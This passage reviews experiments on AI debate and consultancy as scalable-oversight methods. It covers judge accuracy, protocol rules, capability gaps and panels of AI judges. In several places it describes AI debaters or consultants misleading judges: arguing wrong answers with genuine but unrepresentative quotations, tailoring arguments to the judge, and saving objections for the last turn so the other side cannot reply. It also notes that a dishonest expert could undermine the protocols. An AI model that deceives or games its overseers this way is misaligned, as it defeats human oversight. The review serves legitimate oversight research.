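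Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude. Accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when the judge's assigned belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% when it was false. When a consultant argued against the belief, nobody defended it, and the judge often sided with the consultant. In a debate, one side always argues from the general statement that the judge has been told to believe, so the judge can stay in role by agreeing with that side and has new arguments for doing so.

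GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved after the debates whether they had been given a true or a false belief. Their overall accuracy rose by 7 and 10 points respectively, and both gains are statistically significant. But the corrections were modest. Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief still answered only one question in five correctly after the debates, compared with 92% when it had been given no belief.

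### Conflicting instructions

These results may partly measure how a model resolves conflicting instructions. The system prompt requires the judge to keep to its assigned perspective throughout, but the final verdict prompt allows it to revise its belief if the debate gives strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that judges may see these instructions as conflicting, and that some of the changes may therefore not be genuine changes of belief.

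Results from Qwen2.5-7B suggest that the collapse came from combining the debate with the instruction to stay in role. When Qwen received a false belief through the system prompt, its accuracy fell from 44.7% to 13.5% after the debates. With persona capping alone, which doesn't put the belief into the prompt, accuracy fell from 63.1% to 54.4%, about as much as without any induced belief. This is a partial test, because capping barely instilled the false belief (only 37% of Qwen's first answers matched it), so the two versions differ in the strength of the belief as well as in the prompt.

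The verdict prompt raises another problem, which could also affect judges without an induced belief. It includes the judge's earlier answer and an instruction to rely only on that answer and the debate, not on general knowledge. The prompt for the first answer has no such restriction, so a judge that had learned about Concorde in training could use that knowledge in its first answer but was supposed to ignore it in its verdict.

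Some of Claude Sonnet 4's loss may therefore come from the change in instructions. Its accuracy without an induced belief also fell from 84.4% to 76.6% under consultancy, where the prompt contains the same restriction. The restriction can't have had a large effect on every model, since GPT-5.2 improved. Researchers could measure the restriction's effect by giving judges the second prompt without a debate.

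The prompts also complicate the comparison between debate and consultancy. Unlike the debate prompt, the consultancy prompt doesn't repeat the judge's earlier answer. This may be one reason Claude, when it had an induced belief, changed 25% of its answers under consultancy but only 14% after a debate.

### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) reported better results for debate in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They used 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over whether a claim was true, and the judge could question them between rounds. Half of the 68 human participants held mainstream views on the pandemic, and half were sceptical of vaccines and masks.

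Human accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Both belief groups gained about 7 points from debate. Under consultancy, the mainstream group lost 7 points and the sceptical group gained 5.

The published percentages and session counts are enough to calculate how many answers changed in each direction. The table lists these changes alongside the human results from Carro and colleagues.

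| Study and protocol | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

In both studies, consultancy corrected at least as large a share of wrong answers as debate did. Human judges were more accurate after debate because they abandoned far fewer right answers. A consultant who is right can correct a mistaken judge without an opponent, but the opponent matters when the consultant is wrong and the judge is right. In the COVID-19 study, half of the judges who started with the right answer abandoned it when a consultant argued for the wrong one.

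Rahman and colleagues also tested AI judges. Some copies of GPT-4o received a persona with the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of one of the human participants. After debates, these judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. Without a persona, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%. Every type of judge was more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and for Qwen the difference was 19 points.

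Several features of the study favour debate. The debaters could cite web sources that the judge couldn't open, and the side defending the false version could cite pages of misinformation. This created a partial information gap, although nobody verified the quotations, unlike in the QuALITY experiments. The persona prompts also included a set of beliefs for the judge but no instruction to keep them. The judge's instructions were to evaluate the arguments critically and find the truth, so there was less conflict in these prompts than in those Carro and colleagues used.

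The people weren't randomly assigned to debate or consultancy either. All 68 first took part in consultancies, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These 51 had also had practice by then. Their initial accuracy was only about 2 points higher, but careful readers may gain more from a debate than others would.

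The main results for the AI judges compare debate with consultancy and don't include earlier answers, so corrections can't be counted. Rahman and colleagues did measure unaided accuracy for the judges without personas, and they say Qwen "sometimes" improved on it after debates. That is much weaker evidence for debate than its 19-point lead over consultancy.

The advantage of personas is also hard to interpret because the persona prompts included stricter rules about evidence. One rule, absent from the ordinary judge prompt, was to treat a quotation as verified only if it came with a web address. That rule might have raised accuracy even without the personas.

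### A gap that is too small or too large

Carro and colleagues also propose that debate works best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge, because they have little to add if the gap is too small and the judge can't evaluate what they write if it is too large. This would fit the 2024 results of Kenton and colleagues, whose weakest and strongest judges both did worse after debates without a hidden text. On this account, Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to Opus 4.5, the small open models were too far below it, and GPT-5.2 was at a suitable distance.

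The order of the proprietary models doesn't fit the explanation, which Carro and colleagues call tentative. GPT-5.2 is newer than Claude Sonnet 4 and generally more capable, so it should be closer to Opus 4.5 and should have gained less. The human judges don't fit either, because the researchers regard them as furthest from the debaters, yet the humans gained the most.

There is better evidence that a gap can be too large. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested two weak judges, GPT-4o mini and Gemma-3-4B, on 620 expert-level questions. The debating pair was either GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, or GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The study included only questions that exactly one of the two debaters had answered correctly, and each debater defended its own answer.

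The judges averaged 19.6% accuracy alone and 49.2% after a debate. The 30-point difference doesn't measure an improvement in judgement, because a judge alone had to choose among all the options, while a debate put forward just two. Choosing between those two at random would score 50%, and always siding with the more accurate debater would score 64.6%.

Gemma scored between 41% and 52% on all six combinations of debaters and question sets, so it showed almost no ability to tell which side was right. GPT-4o mini's results depended on how hard the questions were. It scored 64% and 69% on GPQA, but only 35% and 33% on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

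The judges did better, averaging 57.0%, when they read the two experts' cases without any replies. The replies therefore seem to have made these judges less accurate. But in the QuALITY experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, where the judge was more capable than the debaters, a full debate worked slightly better than two separate cases.

Jiang and colleagues also compared debate with a collaborative format, in which the two experts try to agree on an answer. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, the collaborative format was 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest judges and about 3 points worse for stronger ones. This pattern is consistent with judges needing a minimum level of ability to follow a dispute. But the comparison provides little evidence about judging skill in the collaborative format, because GPT-4o mini accepted the experts' joint answer in at least 99.5% of cases.

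In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic's lead over the judge in classifying solutions was a better guide than general capability, which may be the wrong thing to measure. They warn, however, that this measure doesn't carry over neatly to assigned debate. The gap between two models may also differ in kind from the gap between a person and a model. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and debaters had similar architectures and training data, and that people overseeing a far more capable system might fail in other ways.

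A direct test would keep the judge and the questions fixed and vary the strength of the debaters. Carro and colleagues used Opus 4.5 in every debate and didn't report how many of the questions it could answer correctly itself, so the gap between the debaters and the judge on those questions is unknown.

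## Structured and unstructured formats

The rules of a debate can also change the verdict. The designer decides how many turns each side gets, how much it may write, what counts as evidence and what the judge should look for. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* adds the choice between debating one proposed answer and comparing two. A structured debate fixes most of these choices in advance, an unstructured debate leaves them open, and many formats fall in between.

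Most experimenters have given AI judges structured debates, so the evidence comes mainly from changing one rule at a time. Khan and colleagues tested such changes most thoroughly, using QuALITY questions about stories the judge couldn't see.

### Number of rounds

Khan and colleagues ran debates and consultancies of up to six rounds on 400 questions. AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds of debate. GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate with more rounds, but weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round. The main experiments still used three rounds, so that a debater could criticise its opponent in the second and defend itself in the third.

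Khan and colleagues think that weaker judges can't deliberate effectively over a long exchange, and suggest that the side with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive as the debate goes on. But when GPT-4-Turbo rated individual arguments, it found the wrong side's less persuasive in later rounds and the correct side's more persuasive. Later rounds therefore seem to contain something useful to a strong judge, though not enough to raise its accuracy. Repetition may be one reason, since in debates that human judges got wrong, the side with the correct answer often repeated quotations it had already used.

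More rounds also mean more text. If each argument has the usual 150-word limit, a six-round debate could run to 1,800 words, compared with 300 for a one-round debate. If a weak judge struggles with more rounds, the cause might be the length rather than the back-and-forth. An experimenter could test this by varying the number of rounds while keeping the total word count fixed.

Other experiments also suggest that replies add little. Arnesen and colleagues found no difference between one-turn and two-turn debates, and Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttals from proposer-critic debates made almost no difference.

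Consultancy became more accurate with more rounds, each of which let the judge question the consultant again. Consultants became less persuasive whether they were defending the correct answer or the wrong one, and Khan and colleagues suggest that asking questions made the judge less inclined to agree. Since accuracy rose, consultants defending the wrong answer must have lost more persuasiveness than those defending the correct one. Debate's lead over consultancy therefore shrinks as the exchange gets longer.

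### Length limits

AI judges tend to favour longer arguments, even when they are worse. Khan and colleagues measured this in a tournament of six debaters on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The debaters were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, each told to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. The debaters' ratings rose with the length of their arguments.

The bias had already made other results hard to interpret. Debaters that revised their arguments after criticism won more often, but the revised arguments were also much longer. Khan and colleagues responded by asking for arguments of about 100 words and rejecting any shorter than 70 or longer than 150.

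A preference for longer arguments makes the judge less accurate when the side with the wrong answer writes more, and a model trained to win would soon learn to write more. If both sides write equally long arguments, neither benefits. Human judges seem less sensitive to length. Their accuracy in debates stayed between 86% and 92% across a series of trial experiments, including one that compared arguments of 80–110 words with arguments of 300–350.

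Debaters can adapt to a length limit in ways its designer didn't intend. In American policy debate, where each speech has a time limit, speakers fit in more arguments by talking at about 300 words per minute, according to *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a 2026 forum post by a former competitive debater. The post raises the possibility that models with a limited number of tokens would develop a similarly compressed language, which a weak judge might not follow.

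### Verified quotations

Quotations made AI judges more accurate in both consultancy and debate, and free argument made them less accurate. Khan and colleagues still used free arguments in their main experiments because people find transcripts with them more natural to read.

In these experiments, a program could check every quotation because it had the whole story. A small forum study, *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, found that a judge's verdicts may be worse when it can check only some claims than when it can check none. The study used questions about an invented conflict over tin and trade routes. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated for three rounds, and the judges were another copy of that model and the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

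One possible explanation is that a judge gives too much weight to whatever it can confirm. Consultants in the QuALITY experiments exploited a similar tendency when they defended a wrong answer with genuine but unrepresentative passages, since checking that a passage is real doesn't establish that it is the one that matters.

### Questions from the judge

In *interactive debate*, the judge can comment after each round or ask either side questions, which lets it steer the debate towards whatever it is unsure about. Khan and colleagues found that interaction still lowered accuracy among AI judges, and no AI judge benefited from it. Human judges were equally accurate with and without interaction.

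The evidence is weaker for some judges than for others. GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions in all of the AI-judged debates, and every judge then read the same transcripts. Other judges, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, couldn't ask their own questions. GPT-4-Turbo was the only judge that read debates with questions from the same model, and it didn't benefit either.

The judge's questions may matter more in consultancy because nobody else is there to question the consultant. In a debate, the opponent has read the story and knows better than the judge where the other side's case is weak. But in the mathematics experiment by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, questions seemed to give the consultant more chances to manipulate the judge.

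### Scoring rubrics, advocates and juries

A *rubric* is a list of criteria that the judge must apply. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested rubrics with AI judges that compared pairs of answers without a debate. The judges' standards changed from one pair of answers to the next, even when the question stayed the same. When a judge first wrote a rubric for the question and applied it to every pair, its verdicts became substantially more consistent. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, so this doesn't show that a rubric would make a debate judge more accurate.

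Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2026), in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, combined a rubric with a debate modelled on a courtroom. Each advocate argues for one of two answers, and a judge scores each side from 1 to 20 on six criteria, including accuracy, clarity and how well it deals with the opponent's points. Five jurors, each with a persona such as a retired ethics professor or a technology entrepreneur, then read the transcript and vote. The judge's scores break ties.

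The system has two versions:

- In the single-round version, *MORE*, three advocates per answer write separate defences, which the system merges into one case for each side.
- In the multi-round version, *SAMRE*, each answer has one advocate, who revises its case after reading the judge's feedback and the opponent's argument. The debate stops when the difference between the scores settles down, when it reaches a token budget or after five rounds.

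GPT-4-Turbo played every role. The answers came from GPT-4-Turbo and three other language models responding to open-ended requests, so "accuracy" here means agreement with human preferences rather than with a known correct answer. In the baseline, one GPT-4-Turbo judge compared the two answers directly. The token counts are for MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions.

| | MT-Bench | AlignBench | AUTO-J | Tokens per comparison |
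|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 72.5% | 68.0% | 70.3% | 850 |
| MORE | 85.1% | 82.3% | 83.9% | 3,050 |
| SAMRE | 86.3% | 83.5% | 85.2% | 4,650 |

These are large gains over direct judgement, but the debate may not have produced them. In a further test of MORE on MT-Bench, Harrasse and colleagues varied the jury. A single juror without a persona scored 72.5%, the same as the single judge. Five jurors without personas scored 81.3%, and five with personas scored 85.1%. If the single juror read the debate, the arguments didn't improve its score. If it didn't, the test can't separate the effect of the debate from that of the jury. To measure the debate's effect, the researchers would need to have the same five jurors vote without one.

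Voting can help by itself. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo for three verdicts on each QuALITY debate, and taking the majority raised accuracy by 4 percentage points. In consultancy, extra votes lowered accuracy by up to half a percentage point. Voting cancels out errors that vary between verdicts, but not errors that the judge makes every time.

The personas are also less relevant to scalable oversight than the overall figures suggest. They added 5.7 points on subjective tasks such as writing and role play, but only 0.5 on coding, mathematics and factual questions. (With personas, MORE scored 80.9% on the subjective tasks and 80.6% on the others. Both are below the overall 85.1%, so the breakdown can't cover the same set of questions.)

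SAMRE's lead of about one point over MORE is weak evidence about the effect of rounds, because the two versions also have different numbers of advocates. In SAMRE, 58% of debates had stopped by the second round. Making debates continue after the scores had settled changed only 6% of verdicts. This agrees with the QuALITY results, where accuracy stopped improving early.

Harrasse and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for using several advocates. They assume that defences of the better answer tend to score higher, and that only an answer's highest-scoring defence counts. They claim that the expected gap between the two answers' scores is therefore wider with several advocates than with one.

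This isn't true in general. Suppose that defences of the correct answer always score 90, while defences of the wrong one score 50 or 90 with equal probability. With one advocate each, the expected gap is 20 points. With three, the wrong answer's best score is 50 only if all three defences are weak, which has a probability of 1/8, so the expected gap falls to

$$(90-50)\times\tfrac{1}{8}=5.$$

Extra attempts can help the weaker case more because it has more room to improve. Khan and colleagues gave the same explanation when best-of-N sampling helped consultants defend wrong answers.

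### A duty to find the point in dispute

In the original proposal for debate, the two sides narrow their disagreement until the judge can settle it. Jiang and colleagues made this narrowing an explicit task in their collaborative format, called *Disagreement Resolution*, but they removed the contest. It works as follows:

1. Two expert models state different answers and give their reasons.
2. Each reads the other's argument and looks for the *crux*, the premise, step or sub-question on which the disagreement depends.
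3. Each reconsiders its confidence, keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument.
4. The discussion ends when the experts agree or after five turns. The judge then reads the transcript and answers.

In the debates used for comparison, neither expert could change its answer. The table shows accuracy on GPQA, on SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines) and on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). For each question, exactly one expert started with the correct answer. In the last two columns, the first figure is with GPT-4o mini as the judge and the second is with Gemma-3-4B.

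| Experts | Questions | Better expert alone | Debate | Disagreement Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GPQA | 60.3% | 63.9%, 50.0% | 67.5%, 65.9% |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | SuperGPQA | 69.3% | 68.3%, 52.0% | 64.7%, 64.7% |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | HLE | 63.6% | 34.7%, 44.3% | 38.6%, 37.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | GPQA | 65.4% | 69.2%, 46.8% | 77.2%, 74.3% |
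| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | SuperGPQA | 68.1% | 41.7%, 46.2% | 66.2%, 66.7% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | HLE | 61.2% | 32.6%, 41.3% | 58.8%, 62.5% |

Disagreement Resolution was more accurate than debate in ten of the twelve comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of them. It averaged 62.1% accuracy, against 49.2% for debate.

The judge had little to do with this improvement. Let $T$ be the share of questions on which the experts end up agreeing on the correct answer, $D$ the share on which they still disagree, and $q$ the judge's chance of picking the right side of a disagreement. Leaving aside rare cases in which the judge ignores the experts, Jiang and colleagues show that

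$$\text{accuracy}\approx T+D\,q.$$

In a debate, the experts always disagree, so accuracy is $q$, which was close to 50% for Gemma. In Disagreement Resolution, the experts disagreed at the end in only 12 of 619 cases, so accuracy was almost entirely $T$. The comparison is therefore mainly between a weak judge's choice and the answer two stronger models reach together.

That joint answer was often wrong. Going by the published percentages, GPT-4o mini was wrong on about 37% of the questions, nearly always because it had accepted a wrong answer that both experts endorsed. Jiang and colleagues call this an *agreement trap*. In each trap, one expert had started with the correct answer and given it up. On HLE, Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 64% of the time before its discussions with GPT-4o, but the judges were right less than 39% of the time afterwards. Across all comparisons, always following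 the better expert would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than Disagreement Resolution.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that well-calibrated experts are more likely to agree on the truth. They cite the average squared error of the experts' confidence scores, which was about 0.1 when the experts kept or adopted a correct answer and about 0.5 when the answer was wrong. But an expert that was always highly confident would show the same pattern. The researchers counted "high" confidence as 0.75, which gives an error of $(0.75-1)^2\approx0.06$ for every correct answer and $(0.75-0)^2\approx0.56$ for every wrong one. GLM-4.6's errors were close to these values, at 0.07 to 0.08 for correct answers and 0.53 to 0.55 for wrong ones. The experts therefore seem to have been confident whether or not they were right.

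The format also depends on honest experts. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow their instructions and acknowledge that a dishonest model could undermine both debate and Disagreement Resolution. But if the experts agree, the judge no longer has an opponent to warn it.

It is also unclear how much the search for a crux contributed, because the experts shared a goal and could change their answers. A more direct test would require debaters to name the crux while keeping their assigned sides.

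### Comparing the formats directly

No experiment appears to compare direct judgement, unstructured debate and structured debate on the same questions with the same judge while holding everything else fixed, so no accuracy or confidence figures isolate the effect of structure as a whole. D3 and Disagreement Resolution each change several rules at once, and the QuALITY experiments change single rules within a format that is already structured.

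In the small forum study *Arguing for the truth*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro held structured debates on BoolQ and MMLU questions, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge. The experimenter called the findings mixed. The debaters sometimes put scientific accuracy first, but they also showed awareness that they were AI systems in a debate, so they may have been adapting their arguments to the judge.

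*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* proposes a rule that a comparison of structured and unstructured formats could test. In some recent training experiments, the critic learned to save its strongest objection for the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Policy debate bans new arguments in the closing speeches. A commenter suggested a similar rule for AI debates, which would allow a late argument only if it responds to something new, and would train the judge to enforce this. Another commenter warned that extra roles and rules would make a protocol harder to analyse mathematically and might reduce the benefits of self-play. The post offers no experimental results. A weak judge might also struggle to recognise which arguments are new.

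A controlled experiment would use the same debaters, assigned answers and total number of words in both kinds of debate. In the unstructured version, the debaters could divide the words between them as they liked and use any evidence. In the structured version, they would have to take fixed turns, use verified quotations and answer the opponent's last point. Further versions would each leave out one rule to show which rules matter. The debaters would also need equal numbers of attempts at each argument. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* gives every protocol the same selection budget in a simpler setting, where a judge classifies an image after seeing 4 of its 36 cells.

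The judge would state its answer and its confidence before and after each debate, with the same instructions both times. At least one weak and one strong judge should take part, since extra rounds affected them differently. Verdicts from several judges who read the same transcript aren't independent, so the analysis should group the verdicts by debate, as Carro and colleagues do in their tests of AI judge panels.

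The experiment would also need many questions. Suppose the judge is right only with the structured format on 12.5% of all questions, and only with the unstructured format on 7.5%. Structure would then improve accuracy by 5 percentage points. With one pair of verdicts per question, an experimenter would need about 625 questions for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

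## When several AI judges argue with one another

The judges described so far worked alone or voted separately, but some researchers let judges discuss the case first. Each judge gives a verdict with reasons, reads what the others wrote and may change its verdict. After a set number of rounds, or once all judges agree, the group gives its verdict, usually by majority. This is the cooperative kind of "multi-agent debate" mentioned earlier, applied to judging.

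A group that discusses a case and then votes could do well because of the vote alone. To measure what the discussion adds, researchers need to compare the final verdict with a majority vote on the judges' first verdicts.

### Correlated errors

If five judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 84% of the time. If they all err on the same questions, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

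*Error correlation* measures how far judges err together. For each judge, write 1 for every question it gets wrong and 0 for every question it gets right. The correlation between two judges' lists is 0 if one judge's errors reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if the two always err together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used the average correlation $\bar\phi$ among $k$ judges to estimate how many independent votes a panel is worth:

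$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

Kohli tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between the judges' errors, $\bar\phi$, was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes ($n_{\text{eff}}$). Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. Adding similar judges can't help much either, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ never exceeds $1/\bar\phi$, which is about 2.6 here.

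The "correct" label in this test was the most common answer among 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the judges' shared errors may be reasonable readings. But Kohli also found an effective panel size of about two when the judges compared pairs of AI responses.

Copies of one model can make even more similar errors. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, used LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of responses in which the judge must pick the response that better follows an instruction. They asked the same model for several verdicts on each pair, treating each verdict as one juror's. Error correlation was 0.94–0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66–0.71 for the MiniMax judges. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one juror to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

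This example shows that extra jurors changed little, but not that correlation cost the jury a large gain. The single judge was right less than half the time, and five independent jurors with a 46.3% chance of being right on every pair would reach only 43%. There is better evidence in the model that Yang and colleagues used to predict jury accuracy. It lets the chance $q$ of a correct vote vary between questions:

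$$q\sim\text{Beta}\bigl(ps,\,(1-p)s\bigr),\qquad s=\frac{1}{\rho}-1,$$

where $p$ is the single judge's accuracy and $\rho$ is the error correlation. When $\rho$ is close to 1, $q$ is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the jurors are usually all right or all wrong. The model's median error on LLMBar was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 points when they assumed independent errors. For a judge that is right 70% of the time, it predicts that five jurors with an error correlation of 0.7 will be right 70.6% of the time, instead of 84%.

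### Discussion until the panel settles

Voting can't remove an error that most judges share, but discussion might, if one judge sees the mistake and explains it. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, tested this with seven copies of one model. Each copy gave a verdict with its reasoning, then read the others' responses and answered again. The discussion ended once all seven agreed. If they still disagreed after ten rounds, the majority verdict was used.

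The table shows results for two of the models on tasks without images.

| Task | Gemini 2.0 Flash, vote | Gemini 2.0 Flash, discussion | Llama 3.1 8B, vote | Llama 3.1 8B, discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 77.8% | 81.8% | 60.3% | 62.6% |
| JudgeBench | 66.1% | 68.1% | 60.8% | 58.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 72.0% | 74.3% | 53.9% | 55.3% |
| BIG-Bench | 81.5% | 82.3% | 81.8% | 74.0% |

Hu and colleagues' study doesn't show a general advantage for discussion over majority voting, although they describe the gains as significant. Across all their models and tasks, discussion did better in 15 comparisons, worse in six and the same in one. Only five of these differences, two gains and three losses, are larger than the margin of error given for the discussion score. Gemini improved on all six tasks, so discussion may suit some models.

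Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that discussion beats majority voting if at least one judge starts with the right line of reasoning. They argue that the average judge becomes more accurate in each round, but they assume that the first majority vote is about as accurate as the average judge. The two accuracies can differ widely. If seven independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 87% of the time. If discussion raised each judge to 80% and made them all agree, the panel would be right 80% of the time, less often than if it had voted at the start.

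Panels tended towards complete agreement. On JudgeBench, the number of correct judges per question was spread out at first, but by the second round, either all seven judges or none were correct on most questions.

The study's *adaptive stability detection* is a rule for deciding how many rounds to run. After each round, Hu and colleagues count the correct judges on each question. They fit a curve to these counts with a mixture of two beta-binomial distributions, which can describe a panel that is mostly right on some questions and mostly wrong on others. This gives a cumulative distribution $F_t$ of the judges' accuracy $\psi$ in round $t$. They then find the largest gap between successive rounds, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

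$$D_t=\max_{0\le\psi\le1}\,\lvert F_t(\psi)-F_{t-1}(\psi)\rvert.$$

The adaptive rule stops the process when $D_t$ is below 0.05 for two rounds in a row. In the experiments this took two to eight rounds, and accuracy was within about one point of the ten-round result. But a fixed limit of three rounds was nearly as good. With Gemini, the adaptive rule took four to eight rounds and gained less than 0.7 points over the fixed limit.

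The rule also requires knowing the correct answers, since it counts how many judges are right. A developer could use it on a labelled sample to choose the number of rounds, but couldn't apply it directly to questions with unknown answers.

Hu and colleagues also tried an adversarial format, in which models argued for and against a position before a judge. With Gemini, this format was less accurate than voting in all five tasks they tested, and less accurate than a single judge in four. They suspect that giving the wrong answer an equal hearing misled the judge.

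### Why discussion may leave average accuracy unchanged

Choi, Zhu and Li argue in *Debate or Vote* (2025) that discussion among identical models does not change their expected accuracy. Their mathematical model works as if each judge had an urn of balls, with a different colour for each answer. The judge draws a ball at random, gives the answer it stands for and puts it back. It then adds one ball of the matching colour for every answer it heard in that round, including its own.

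Suppose five identical judges each start with six balls for the right answer and four for the wrong one. On average, three of the five give the right answer, so each urn then holds nine right balls out of fifteen. The chance of a right answer is still 60%. In a lucky round, all five are right and the chance rises to 11/15, or 73%. In an unlucky one, only one is right and it falls to 7/15, or 47%. These changes cancel out on average. If an urn holds $S$ balls, the judge hears $N$ answers and the chance of a right answer is $p_t$, then

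$$E[p_{t+1}\mid p_t]=\frac{S\,p_t+N\,p_t}{S+N}=p_t.$$

Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. The result requires each judge to hear from judges that are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. Identical judges that all hear one another meet this condition. The condition can fail when the judges are different models, or when each judge hears only some of the others.

The model also leaves out the judges' reasons, so each answer adds one ball however good or bad the argument behind it. If judges gave more weight to sound arguments, average accuracy would rise. The theorem therefore describes judges that go by how often each answer is given, and only experiments can show how closely real judges resemble them.

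Discussion can make the group's verdict worse even if the judges' average accuracy stays the same. If five judges vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. If discussion makes them unanimous without improving their average accuracy, the group loses the benefit of independent votes and is right only 60% of the time.

Choi and colleagues tested five copies of a model on seven benchmarks, most of which involved answering questions rather than judging answers. The copies' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round. With Qwen2.5-7B, a vote without discussion scored 76.9%, while discussion scored 73.8% after two rounds and 70.5% after five. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

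*Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports a similar result for judges that looked for faulty steps in a chain of reasoning. In four of six panels, discussion did better than a plain list of every fault any juror had reported, and in the other two it did worse. Most of the improvement came from pooling the jurors' separate findings. A majority vote did poorly on this task because jurors rarely picked exactly the same step.

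### Proposed remedies

If the expected gain from discussion is zero because right and wrong answers carry equal weight, a remedy has to favour right answers. Choi and colleagues first had each copy keep its answer once it was right. This raised accuracy well above that of voting, but it requires knowing the correct answer. Their two practical versions relied on the majority answer instead. In one, a copy kept its answer if it matched the majority. In the other, a copy adopted the majority answer with 30% probability. With Qwen and two rounds, both versions raised average accuracy from about 73% to 76%, which was still slightly below a vote without discussion.

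Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, proposed two other changes. The first is to start with more varied answers. They sampled ten answers and chose five with as much variety as possible. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the chance of having at least one correct starting answer from 79% to 91%. It doesn't change how the models respond to one another.

The second change is to have the models share how confident they are. Zhu and colleagues trained models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10 and to use the other models' ratings when revising their own answers. The training rewarded correct answers and well-calibrated ratings. If confident answers are right more often than less confident ones, and models give them more weight, expected accuracy rises from round to round.

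The two changes together beat majority voting in all 16 comparisons, by between 0.2 and 7.1 points. Some of this gain may come from training, because the voting baseline used untrained models. Zhu and colleagues also trained models to combine answers without a reward for calibration. These models scored lower in 15 of the 16 comparisons, so confidence probably contributed. The tasks were again question answering. A confidently wrong judge would lead the others toward a wrong answer.

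### Panels that discuss a debate

Carro and colleagues tested panels in the setting most relevant to scalable oversight. Each judge first read one of the study's debates and answered again. The panel then held three rounds of discussion, in which the judges gave their main points, replied to one another and issued final verdicts.

The panels had three or seven judges. Some consisted only of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while the judges on mixed panels came from five models and had demographic personas. Each judge's system prompt induced a true or false belief. Each debate went to two panels, one with a narrow majority of true beliefs and one with a narrow majority of false ones. Accuracy near 50% therefore results from this design and doesn't show that the judges knew nothing about the topics.

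| Panel | Accuracy after the debate | Accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude judges, required to agree | 48.96% | 44.04% |
| Seven Claude judges, free to disagree | 50.94% | 48.09% |
| Seven mixed judges, free to disagree | 58.26% | 64.29% |

The loss from forced consensus is statistically significant (p = 0.022). It came from panels in which most judges held the true belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Going by the averages, accuracy rose by less than one percentage point when most judges held a false belief. Requiring agreement therefore gave a single mistaken judge a chance to overturn a correct majority.

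For the seven Claude judges, the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The mixed panel's gain is much clearer (p = 0.006), but its accuracy had been 61.3% before the debate. About half of the six-point gain therefore made up for a dip after the debate, although that dip wasn't statistically significant.

The mixed panels varied both models and personas, so the experiment can't show which kind of variety helped. Carro and colleagues also didn't test voting in mixed panels. The figures for panels free to disagree are averages over individual judges, and a vote on the judges' first verdicts might have produced as large a gain as discussion did.

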